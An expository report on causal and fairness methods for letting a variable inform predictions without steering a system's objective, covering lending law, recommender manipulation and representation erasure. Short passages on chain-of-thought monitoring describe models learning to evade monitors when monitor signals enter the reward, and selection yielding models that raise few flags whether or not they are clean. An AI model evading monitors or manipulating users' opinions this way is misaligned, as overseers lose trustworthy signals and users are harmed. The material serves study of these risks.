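# Using a variable for prediction without letting it govern the objective: firewall designs and the audit regress

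## What it means to use a variable without aiming at it

A predictive system often has access to facts that it must not act on, or must not act on in certain ways. A bank's scoring model may forecast repayment more accurately if it uses the applicant's ethnic group, but the law forbids the bank to lend on that basis. The same problem arises in statistical work on fair prediction, and in research on AI agents when a system could do better at its task by changing something it should leave alone. Let Z, the excluded variable, be such a fact. The system may use Z to predict, but Z may not govern its objective, which is whatever the system ranks its options by. Z governs the objective when it changes that ranking in a forbidden way.

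Confining Z to prediction is difficult because a prediction is usually useful only if it changes a decision. If Z improves the prediction and the prediction influences the decision, then Z influences the decision too, unless someone has put a barrier between them.

### Three cases

American lenders work under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a creditor to consider any information it obtains, provided it does not use the information to discriminate on a prohibited basis. But a creditor may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor, so long as it does not count the age of an elderly applicant (62 or over) against them. The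 age rule is about as close as the law comes to the problem in its pure form, because it lets a variable inform the score but forbids one particular use of it.

The line between using a variable and aiming at it is disputed. Regulation B used to contain an "effects test", under which a plaintiff could challenge a neutral-looking policy because it fell more heavily on one group. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, removed the test, effective 90 days later. The official comment now covers a neutral criterion only if it works as a proxy designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a protected group. It therefore doesn't cover a postcode score that unintentionally hurts one group, which was at least open to challenge under the old wording. The change may not last. On October 29, Rouzer (2026) announced a federal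 lawsuit against it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

The second case is a recommender, a program that picks posts for a user. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes one whose designers want it to get clicks by matching posts to each user's interests, not by serving polarising content that makes the user's clicks easier to predict. The program needs information about the user's opinions but must not manipulate them. Rewarding it for producing good opinions would require someone to decide which opinions are good. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes removing the incentive to manipulate opinions. Not every change of opinion is harmful, and *Solutions to preference manipulation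 in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that some users welcome the changes that content brings about. The designers want to prevent the program from using such changes as a means to get clicks.

In the third case, Z is a reading taken from the system itself. Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor is a person, test or other model that checks the system. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious or potentially harmful behaviour. The monitor is used for prediction, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Problems arise when the reading becomes part of the reward in reinforcement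 learning, the kind of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), once the monitor's signal dominates the reward, the model may mainly learn to evade the monitor. The reading can also enter the reward by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses an episode at OpenAI in which automated graders scored chains of thought during some of the training of recent models.

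The cases differ in ways that matter for design. A credit score doesn't change the applicant's ethnicity, but the posts a recommender shows can change the opinions it relies on. In the training run, the developer makes the predictions, and the reward must not depend on Z.

Several fields came to this problem separately, and it has no single name. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) records the terms "blindness" and "treatment parity" for leaving Z out of the data, and "proxy discrimination" for the influence that gets through anyway. *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries* (2019) uses the term "unintended feature leakage". Work on recommenders uses "preference manipulation" or "induced preference shifts", the latter in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a part of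 the world "delicate" when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. None of these terms covers all three cases. This report therefore uses two convenient labels, "firewall" for any design that lets Z inform predictions while blocking at least one of the ways Z could govern, and "audit regress" for the worry that each monitor needs a further monitor.

### Predictions, proxies and causes

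A prediction is an estimate of something not yet known, such as the chance that a borrower will default. An objective is a standard for choosing, such as profit or clicks. The two are easy to confuse because one piece of software can contain both, but a bank could estimate risk with one program and set its lending policy with another.

Conditioning on a variable means restricting attention to the cases where it has a given value. P(Z=1 | X=1) is the share of cases with Z=1 among those with X=1. In an invented lending example, X is the type of postcode an applicant lives in and Z is the applicant's group, each coded 0 or 1. The true risk of default is 0.10 + 0.10X + 0.10Z, so living in postcode type 1 and belonging to group 1 each add ten percentage points. Half the applicants live in postcode type 1, so P(X=1) = 0.5. The groups live mostly apart, with P(Z=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Z=1 | X=0) =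 0.2.

| Default risk | Group Z=0 | Group Z=1 |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode type X=0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Postcode type X=1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A proxy is a variable that can stand in for another, as postcode type can stand in for group here. Tschantz distinguishes two claims that use the word. Calling zip code a proxy for race in lending reports a correlation, whereas saying that a scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race makes a claim about how the model works. Correlations vary in degree and are so common that, he warns, an auditor who went looking for proxies could find many. Evidence that a model actually uses the proxy is harder to find and more informative.

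A correlation does not show what causes what, so researchers represent causes with a causal graph, which has a node for each variable, an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no loops. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing into it, and a directed path follows the arrows forward. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Everitt, Fox and colleagues write that information flows both ways along an arrow but influence flows only forward. For example, wet ground is evidence of rain, but hosing the lawn does not cause rain. A predictor can therefore use any informative connection, including backward ones, while an agent that wants to change something can use only forward ones.

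A structural causal model adds to the graph a rule for each variable, which computes the variable's value from its parents and a background term that covers everything the graph leaves out. Intervening on X means setting its value from outside the model. The intervention do(X=1) replaces the rule for X with the constant 1 and leaves all the other rules unchanged.

Tschantz shows how far intervening can be from conditioning with the example of a parole board whose model predicts which prisoners will avoid reconviction for five years. The board conditions on the prediction when it counts how many of the prisoners predicted to avoid reconviction actually avoid it, and the result measures the model's accuracy. Overriding the model and releasing everyone would be an intervention. The board could hardly learn how many prisoners would then avoid reconviction without running the experiment, though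 a good causal model of criminality might approximate the number.

A counterfactual concerns one particular case, such as whether this applicant would have got the loan had she belonged to the other group. To work it out, an analyst holds the background terms at her values, intervenes on her group and recomputes everything downstream. The answer depends on the causal graph. If the graph has a directed path from group to postcode, her postcode may change, and a model that uses only postcodes may then reach a different decision. Without such a path, both stay the same. Two analysts can accept every number in the lending table and still disagree about the counterfactual, because the numbers do not determine which arrows belong in the graph.

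One can also nest counterfactuals. Everitt and colleagues ask how often a user would click on one set of posts if she held the opinions a different set would have given her. This isolates the effect that posts have on clicks by changing the user's opinions, which is the effect the recommender's designers object to.

### Four ways for Z to govern

The simplest is *response*, which means that the decision would differ if Z had a different value. Suppose the invented lender feeds both variables into its model and approves any applicant with a risk below 0.15. Two people from postcode type 0 apply. The one in group 0 has a risk of 0.10 and gets the loan, and the one in group 1 has a risk of 0.20 and does not. A decision can respond to Z even when Z is not an input to the model. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school. In their example,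 race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. A model without race as an input would still predict a different grade for the same student had her race been different. Response is not always bad, since an AI system ought to respond to its off switch.

A *proxy effect* occurs when an allowed variable receives extra weight because it carries information about Z. This can happen even if Z has no causal effect on anything. If the invented lender deletes the group column and retrains, the learning algorithm will tend to give postcode type more than the 0.10 that it adds to risk by itself, because postcode type also carries information about the missing group variable. The lender may use the 0.10, and only the weight above it is suspect. Tschantz reports that, for this reason, few researchers favour simply hiding the variable. Everitt, Fox and colleagues regard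 a formal understanding of proxies as an open question.

With *control*, the system acts to change Z because the change serves its objective. For example, it may be easier to predict what an agitated user will click on, in which case a recommender can raise its click rate by posting things that agitate people. Removing opinions from the reward does not fix this. Farquhar and colleagues explain that an agent can have reason to change Z even when its reward omits Z, so long as Z affects something the reward does count, such as clicks. A recommender may also alter opinions as a by-product of serving good articles, which is influence without control. Because by-products can also do damage, Farquhar and colleagues add that removing the incentive leads to safe outcomes only where unintended side effects on Z are unlikely to be bad.

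*Selection* is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't show up in the written objective. The training process, or the people running it, keeps the models that score well on Z even though the objective omits Z. For example, a developer might train twenty models with a reward that doesn't use the monitor, keep the one with the fewest flags, train twenty variants of that one, and so on. After enough rounds, the surviving models raise few flags, whether or not they are clean.

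*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that automated selection can lead a learner to influence what it predicts, even when nobody changes its reward. The researchers gave a learner two random quantities to predict, both averaging zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting above 0.5 for one quantity made the other less variable, and so easier to predict, at the next step. Learners did not exploit this under ordinary training. The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best fifth. Learners now often exploited the effect, although the error measure was the same. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. These are toy environments designed to offer this opportunity,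 so the results don't indicate how often such behavior occurs in deployed systems.

People can act as the outer loop. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) warns that analysts who keep adjusting a trading model until it passes a fixed diagnostic may be overfitting to the audit without improving the model's actual predictive power.

A firewall that closes one of these routes may leave the others open, as happens when a lender deletes the group column. The first step is therefore to state the prohibition explicitly, because an unstated one offers little protection. In *LeakBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical prediction, the forbidden variables are those that a hospital would not yet have at the moment of prediction. A procedure that picked variables purely for accuracy chose them anyway. So did a fairly small code-writing language model, which dropped them once it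 was explicitly instructed to predict at admission. The next step is to choose a design that blocks the routes that matter in the particular case. Control, for example, matters for a recommender but can mostly be ignored for a lender. Then someone has to test whether the design holds and, because any test could itself be flawed, decide when to stop checking.

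## Stating what the variable must not do

An auditor cannot check the rule "ethnicity must not govern lending" without knowing what the lender chooses, what it maximises and which influences of ethnicity the rule forbids. A causal influence diagram specifies the first two. It is a causal graph with separate nodes for the agent's decision and for what the agent maximises. Everitt and colleagues use it to define several incentives, each with a test that needs only the graph. Someone still has to judge which influences to forbid, but the diagram helps to state that judgement exactly.

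### Drawing the decision

A decision node stands for the agent's choice, and a utility node stands for a quantity that the agent maximises. Structure nodes stand for everything else. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow from a variable into the decision node, called an information link, means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. All other arrows run from cause to effect.

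The decision node has no rule for computing its value until a policy supplies one. A policy turns observations into a choice, possibly with some randomness. With a policy in place, the diagram and the rules for the other nodes form an ordinary structural causal model, so an analyst can intervene on variables and work out counterfactuals. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

In the university example, race affects the grade through the high school and then the quality of the student's education. The decision is the predicted grade, which has information links from high school and gender. The utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades. Everitt and colleagues assume that gender has no effect on grades in this imaginary group of students.

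### What the agent would use

An agent has value of information for Z if observing Z before deciding could raise its expected utility. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates this with a game that awards one point for guessing how a fair coin landed. Seeing the coin first raises the player's expected score from 0.5 to 1, so the value of information is 0.5. For any other variable, the analyst compares the best achievable expected utility with and without an information link from Z to the decision. This works only if Z is not an effect of the decision, because otherwise the link would create a loop.

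An analyst who has the graph but no numbers can still ask whether Z could have value of information under some numbers that fit the graph. She adds the link and traces every path between Z and the utility, ignoring the direction of the arrows and treating the decision and the other observations as known. A known variable blocks a path if it sits in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or is a common cause (A ← B → C). Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless B or one of its effects is known. For example, rain and a garden hose may be unrelated, but once someone has seen the wet ground, learning that the hose was on makes rain less likely. If every path is blocked under these rules, known as d-separation, Z has no value of information whatever the numbers are.

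The high school passes the test for value of information, because the path through education and grade to accuracy stays open. Gender fails because its paths to accuracy are blocked. One runs through the predicted grade, and knowing the prediction blocks it. Another runs from gender to the prediction and back up to the high school. Knowing the prediction would open this path, but knowing the high school blocks it. Race has no value of information either, since its only connection to the grade runs through the high school, which the predictor already takes as input.

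### What the agent would respond to

The predictor may still respond to race. A policy responds to Z if intervening on Z changes the decision for at least one setting of the background terms. Z has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A badly trained predictor might respond to gender even though the task does not reward it for doing so.

In the graphical test, the analyst first deletes the information links from observations that cannot help the decision, which in this diagram removes the link from gender. She then looks for a directed path from Z to the decision. Race still has one, through the high school, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. It admits none on gender, although gender is an input and race is not.

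Everitt and colleagues then redesign the system by removing the predictor's access to the high school. This removes the directed path from race, and with it the response incentive. But race now has value of information, because no known variable stands between race and the grade. If information about race reaches the predictor again, perhaps through an input that turns out to correlate with race, the predictor will use it. Value of information is therefore a useful warning that a firewall that currently holds could fail. The redesign also reduces accuracy. The only input left is gender, which carries no information about grades in this example, so the best the predictor can do is give every student the same prediction.

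### What the agent would try to change

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable Z only if it can raise its utility by influencing Z. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a chess program that would gain if its opponent resigned at once but cannot make that happen. They argue that earlier definitions overstated the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour by counting cases like this one.

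In the recommender's diagram, the user's original opinions inform a model of those opinions, which the recommender observes when it picks posts. The posts and the original opinions together shape the user's influenced opinions. The utility is clicks, which depend on the posts and the influenced opinions. Let U be the clicks, and let U(O_d) be the clicks the same posts would get if the user held the opinions that some other posts, d, would have given her. The recommender has a control incentive on her influenced opinions if, for every optimal policy, there is some d for which the expected value of U(O_d), given what the recommender has observed, differs from that of U.

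In an invented example, a user clicks on half of the calm posts she sees, which leave her calm, and on 70 per cent of the inflammatory posts, which agitate her. The best policy is therefore to show inflammatory posts. Had she stayed calm, she would have clicked on only 40 per cent of them, so the click rate falls from 70 to 40 per cent when we swap in the opinions that calm posts would have produced. The recommender gains those 30 points by agitating her. If she would have clicked on 70 per cent of the inflammatory posts even when calm, the swap would make no difference, and her agitation would be a by-product.

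A diagram admits a control incentive on Z if a directed path runs from the decision through Z to the utility. Here, such a path runs from posts through influenced opinions to clicks, so the diagram admits a control incentive on influenced opinions. The diagram represents the user's original opinions separately, upstream of the posts, where the recommender cannot affect them. The recommender may respond to these original opinions as long as it gains nothing from changing her later ones.

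By-products need a separate condition, so Carey adds the impact incentive. It exists if every optimal policy moves Z more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. The graph allows an impact incentive whenever Z and a utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if no path leads from Z to the utility node. Penalising the agent for Z's distance from the baseline can limit the impact, but it also makes Z part of the agent's score, which gives the agent a reason to control Z to keep it close. A designer who only wants to prevent manipulation can therefore let opinions drift, but keeping them near the baseline may require accepting some control over them.

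These tests can rule an incentive out for certain, but a positive result only means that the graph permits one. They don't measure how strong an incentive is, and they depend on the graph's arrows being correct. Everitt and colleagues reply that the arrows often follow from design choices, which the developer knows. The tests are also defined for a single decision. Carey shows that their negative results carry over to agents that make several. An analyst can treat all but one of the decisions as chance events, and any incentive the test then rules out is also absent from the larger problem.

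The result also depends on what the analyst draws as the agent. Carey discusses a program that uses Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose its action affects the next state of the world, which affects its reward. If the analyst draws the whole program as the agent, there is a control incentive on the next state. If she draws only the component that picks the highest estimate, the next state is a side effect and there is no control incentive, even though the program behaves the same way. An analyst can miss selection in a similar way if the diagram shows the trained model but omits the process that chose it. A developer who worries about selection should draw a second diagram in which the decision is which model to keep.

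### Counterfactual fairness

Fairness researchers arrived at the idea of non-response independently. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it is the same in the actual world and in a counterfactual world where she belongs to a different demographic group. They tried the approach on predicting success in law school. In the notation of influence diagrams, a policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if

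P(D_a′ = d | inputs, A = a) = P(D = d | inputs, A = a)

for every decision d, every combination of inputs that occurs and every pair of values a and a′. The left side is the counterfactual for people who have attribute a and the given inputs. Changing their attribute to a′ may change the inputs themselves. The chance of each decision must stay the same.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a fully specified model with one decision, a response incentive on A exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to A. When there is such an incentive, any counterfactually fair policy therefore has lower expected utility than an optimal one. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that a decision can be counterfactually unfair only if A is among its direct or indirect causes. By that test, the university's predictor could be unfair with respect to either gender or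 race, because both have a directed path to the prediction, whereas the incentive test leaves only race as a concern.

When there is no response incentive, the theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal policy is counterfactually fair. Other optimal policies might not be, and training might not find an optimal policy at all. A designer can therefore use the incentive tests to help choose a system, but not to certify the trained model.

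### Marking which influences are allowed

Counterfactual fairness forbids Z from affecting the decision by any route, which is often more than people want. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) discusses admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. After adjustment for department, their rate was slightly higher than the men's. Whether the lower overall rate was discriminatory depends on whether one accepts gender's influence on choice of department.

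Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable *resolving* if Z influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. Unresolved discrimination occurs if a directed path runs from Z to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If the university declares high school a resolving variable, the influence of race on predicted grades becomes permissible, even though the predictor and the model's numbers stay the same. With no resolving variables, the criterion bans every directed path from Z to the decision.

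This approach treats every influence of Z as suspect unless somebody has justified it. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a more lenient one, which allows every influence except those that pass through a marked *proxy*, such as a name or the language an applicant speaks at home. A predictor R shows no proxy discrimination if P(R | do(proxy = p)) is the same for every value p. The effect of a proxy is easier to study than the effect of race, because an experimenter can change the name on an application but not the applicant's race. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that this condition applies to groups, whereas counterfactual fairness concerns individuals.

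Deleting the proxy from the inputs may not be enough. Suppose another feature F depends on Z and on the proxy P, with F = cZ + bP + noise, and the score is R = mP + nF. Setting P to p from outside gives

R = (m + nb)p + n(cZ + noise).

If a designer drops P from the score, m is zero, but the proxy still contributes nbp through F. Keeping P lets the designer set m = −nb, which cancels the proxy's influence. The term in cZ remains, which the lenient approach allows. So the model needs access to the proxy to remove its influence.

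Kilbertus and colleagues use "proxy" to mean a variable that Z affects. The proxy effect described earlier is broader, since postcode can stand in for ethnic group even if ethnic group has no causal influence on where people live.

A label on a variable is too coarse when acceptable and unacceptable influences run through the same variable. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which race affects a student's educational opportunities, which in turn affect both her preparation for college and her score on an admissions test. A college might accept the influence of race through preparation but reject its influence through the direct route from opportunities to the test score, which may reflect cultural bias or access to test coaching. Path-specific fairness covers this case. The analyst recomputes the student's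 test score using the opportunities she would have had as a member of the other group, but leaves her preparation unchanged. The admission rate must not change as a result. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it tedious to judge every path, and argue that labelling variables covers most relevant cases.

Under either method, data alone cannot show whether a predictor discriminates. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even after people agree which variables are resolving, no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the attribute, the features and the outcome can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. This is because two different causal graphs can produce the same data, and the predictor may be discriminatory in only one of them.

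### Why use and non-response conflict

Suppose Z is an input that has value of information and does not affect any of the other inputs. A policy that never responds to Z could run just as well with Z disconnected, so its expected utility can't exceed the best possible without Z. Since Z has value of information, some policy that uses Z does better than that. Every optimal policy therefore responds to Z, and a ban on all response would exclude it. The invented lender, for example, can profit from knowing an applicant's group only by treating people from the same postcode type differently.

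An exception arises when Z affects another input. Suppose the wording of an admissions test lowers the score of every member of group 1 by ten points. A university that knows an applicant's group can add the ten points back. Had she belonged to the other group, her raw score would have been ten points different, but the correction would have made up the difference. The university's decision uses her group without responding to it, just as the designer in the linear example uses a proxy to cancel its influence. A ban on response therefore still lets the system use Z to remove Z's effects from other data, but not as evidence about the outcome. A rule against considering Z at all, like the one on race in Regulation B, would on its face forbid the correction too.

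A ban on control creates no such conflict. A recommender can respond to a user's original opinions in every choice it makes and still have no reason to change them. One way to achieve this is a path-specific objective, which ignores clicks gained through changed opinions. A lender always satisfies a ban on control because lending decisions have no effect on ethnicity, so the ban would permit open discrimination. With an off switch, the designer wants the agent to respond to the switch but not control it. The instruction "do not let Z govern" therefore requires different conditions in different systems, and the designer has to specify which routes are banned.

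### Objections to the causal definitions

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that causal definitions of fairness are poor rules for designing policies. In their main example, a college with a limited number of places sees each applicant's race and test score, and wants both more graduates and a more diverse class. They prove that policies constrained by any of the common causal definitions almost always produce fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could achieve without the constraint. Under one prominent definition, the college must admit all applicants with the same probability, regardless of qualifications.

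Some loss was predictable, because a response incentive already implies that non-response lowers the agent's utility. The new finding is that everyone in a wide class of stakeholders loses, including those who want more diversity. This is a strong argument against adopting counterfactual fairness to improve outcomes. It is weaker against people who think race should not affect an admission decision whatever the outcome, since they already accept that the rule may lead to worse outcomes.

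*Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on fairness in testing, defends causal methods because they allow counterfactual questions and help explain how and why unfairness occurs. This is compatible with Nilforoshan and colleagues' findings, since a causal graph can show how race influences a decision without requiring that every such influence be removed.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, object that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, a much simpler definition that requires a decision to be statistically independent of the attribute. They argue that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not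 Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence.

The lending example suggests that the equivalence can hold only for causal graphs in which the variable and its proxy have no common cause. Suppose family history influences both group and postcode, and neither influences the other. A lender that approves everyone in postcode type 0 and nobody else is counterfactually fair, because changing an applicant's group would leave her postcode and her loan as they were. Yet it approves 80 per cent of group 0 and 20 per cent of group 1. The example also shows that a ban on response doesn't stop proxy effects.

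A more basic difficulty is saying what it means to change someone's race while leaving her the same person. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the analyst must first decide which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by studying perceived race, for example by changing the name on a job application. This answers a narrower question, because it leaves out any effect of race on the applicant's schooling. The difficulty hardly arises for a monitor's reading, because a developer can overwrite it.

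### From prohibition to condition

The table below lists the conditions a designer can choose from. Postcode type in the lending example would keep its weight of 0.10 under the ban on proxy effects. The condition for selection is non-response, and it applies to whoever or whatever chooses the model.

| Prohibition | Formal condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| No response to Z | Intervening on Z never changes the decision | Using Z to cancel its effects on other inputs; giving weight to variables that merely correlate with Z |
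| No response except by accepted routes | Every directed path from Z to the decision passes through a resolving variable, or the decision is path-specifically fair | Influence of Z through the accepted variables or paths |
| No influence through a marked proxy | P(R \| do(proxy = p)) is the same for every p | Influence of Z by any other route |
| No proxy effect | Each allowed variable gets only the weight it has when Z is held fixed | The allowed variable's own contribution to the prediction |
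| No control of Z | No instrumental control incentive; it is enough that no directed path runs from the decision through Z to the utility | Responding to Z; changing Z as a by-product |
| No large impact on Z | Z stays within a chosen distance of where a baseline policy would have left it | Responding to Z; acting to hold Z near the baseline |
| No selection on Z | The choice of which model to keep does not respond to Z | Reading Z for purposes that do not affect the choice of model |

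## Hiding the variable from the model

The simplest firewall is to delete Z from the data. The developer gives up whatever Z would have added to the predictions, but nobody has to control how the model uses it. Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, notes that machine-learning researchers call this "fairness through unawareness" and widely regard it as naive. Regulators have found it more attractive. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule that would have shielded housing algorithms from some discrimination claims if they used neither protected attributes nor close proxies for them. The department dropped the provision from the final rule because it thought it was too early to address algorithms directly.

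### What deletion does to the other weights

Suppose an outcome Y depends on an allowed variable X and on Z:

Y = a + bX + cZ + noise,

where the noise is unrelated to X and Z. A developer who trains on both variables recovers b as the weight on X. Without Z, ordinary least squares gives X the weight Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Substituting the first equation for Y turns this into

b + c · Cov(X, Z)/Var(X) = b + cδ,

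where δ is the slope one would get from predicting Z from X. Statisticians call the extra term, cδ, omitted-variable bias. It is the proxy effect expressed as a number. It disappears only if Z adds nothing to the prediction once X is known (c = 0) or if X and Z are uncorrelated (δ = 0).

In the invented lending example, b and c are both 0.10. Since X is either 0 or 1, δ is the difference between the two postcode types in their share of group 1, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Deleting the group column adds 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 to the weight on postcode type. Averaging over the groups in each postcode type gives the same answer. Without the group column, the model predicts 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.28 for postcode type 1 and 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12 for type 0. Postcode itself accounts for 0.10 of the 0.16 gap, and the proxy effect accounts for the other 0.06. More data would not shrink the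 proxy effect, because 0.28 is the most accurate prediction for a type 1 resident whose group is unknown.

| Applicant | True risk | Prediction without Z |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode type 0, group 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Postcode type 0, group 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Postcode type 1, group 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Postcode type 1, group 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Deleting the group column helps members of group 1 in postcode type 0, who now get loans at the 0.15 cut-off that the full model would have refused them. Members of group 0 in postcode type 1 now look riskier than they are, because most of their neighbours belong to group 1. Group 1's average prediction was 0.16 higher than group 0's under the full model and is now 0.096 higher. The difference would have been 0.06 if postcode had kept only its own weight of 0.10. A lender that has deleted the group column can't calculate any of these figures.

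The bias also misleads people who inspect the model to learn which factors matter. Xiang imagines an algorithm that predicts mortality to help decide between treatment and hospice care. In its data, women die less often than men. If the algorithm is given weight but not sex, it will overstate the importance of weight, because women weigh less on average. Weight may well affect mortality too, so a doctor inspecting the model could not tell how much of weight's apparent importance is real.

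Tschantz calls it "substituting" when a model uses a proxy because the target is missing. An auditor who has Z can look for this by training the model with and without Z and comparing the weights. In the lending example, the model uses postcode either way, and the deletion accounts only for the rise in postcode's weight from 0.10 to 0.16.

A developer could delete the proxies too, but would then lose their legitimate contribution to the prediction, and there may be too many to delete. Xiang points out that variables only weakly correlated with a protected attribute can predict it strongly in combination. Suppose each of 25 variables matches an applicant's group 60 per cent of the time, so that none looks like a close proxy, and their errors are independent. Going with the majority then identifies the group about 85 per cent of the time, or about 98 per cent with 101 such variables.

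### What models pick up from text and images

With text and images, there may be no column to delete. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small neural networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that the tweet writers' race, gender and age were unrelated to the task. They then trained a second classifier to recover these attributes from each network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from a tweet before giving an answer. Guessing would have been right half the time. The classifier identified race 64.5 per cent of the time from the sentiment network and 71.5 per cent from the mention network, and gender and age about 60 per cent of the time. Race was unusually easy to recover because its labels came partly from the words people used.

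Images raise the same problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which deep models recognised patients' race from radiographs. One of its own datasets contains 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The model had to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Even among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could detect the tube from the representation with an AUROC of 0.87. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

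An attacker's success shows that the information is present, but the model's decisions may not depend on it. In the X-ray case, there is some evidence that they did. The diagnosis alone predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. A simple classifier's pneumothorax score predicted it slightly better, at 0.909, which suggests that the classifier was using the tube as a shortcut.

### Training against an adversary

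A stronger form of hiding removes Z from the representation. In adversarial training, an encoder computes the representation, a classifier uses it to perform the task, and an adversary predicts Z from it. Training adjusts the adversary to predict Z more accurately and the encoder to make those predictions less accurate. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the representation appears to contain no information about Z.

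Elazar and Goldberg found that adversarial training did not fully remove the attributes from the encoder's output. Their adversaries' accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, as intended. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same data. It predicted the attributes with 56.0 to 63.1 per cent accuracy, depending on the task and attribute. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, its accuracy for race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0 to 59.7 per cent.

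One likely reason is that the encoder only has to defeat the adversary as it is at each step of training, whereas a new classifier can train on the finished representation for as long as needed. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped in some settings but not in others. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the network could not learn its task at all. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that developers should not trust the adversary's score and should check the result with a separately trained classifier, which auditors call a probe.

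### Erasing the variable exactly

Later methods replaced the contest with a mathematical guarantee, at the price of a narrower goal. They protect only against linear predictors, which multiply each number in the representation by a fixed weight and add up the results. One method, RLACE, still pitted a linear predictor against a restricted edit of the representation, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, showed that no contest is necessary. If H is the representation and Z has two values, then

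no linear predictor of Z from H beats a constant guess ⇔ E[H | Z = 1] = E[H | Z = 0] ⇔ Cov(H, Z) = 0.

One direction of the first equivalence holds because a linear score's average over a group equals its value at the group's average representation. If both groups have the same average representation, every linear score has the same average in both. LEACE makes the average representations equal by rescaling H so that it varies equally in every direction, removing the direction that covaries with Z, and undoing the rescaling. Among edits of this kind that make the averages equal, it changes the representation least.

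The researchers tested LEACE on short biographies, using representations from the language model BERT to predict each person's profession. After they erased gender, logistic regression could no longer recover it, and accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The gap between men and women in the classifier's rate of correctly identifying members of a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased representations.

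Part of the explanation may be that LEACE equalises averages over all men and all women, whereas the gap compares men and women in the same profession. These two goals conflict, as He and colleagues prove. If Z is associated with the outcome, linear erasure over the whole population must either remove the linear information about the outcome or leave some about Z among people with the same outcome.

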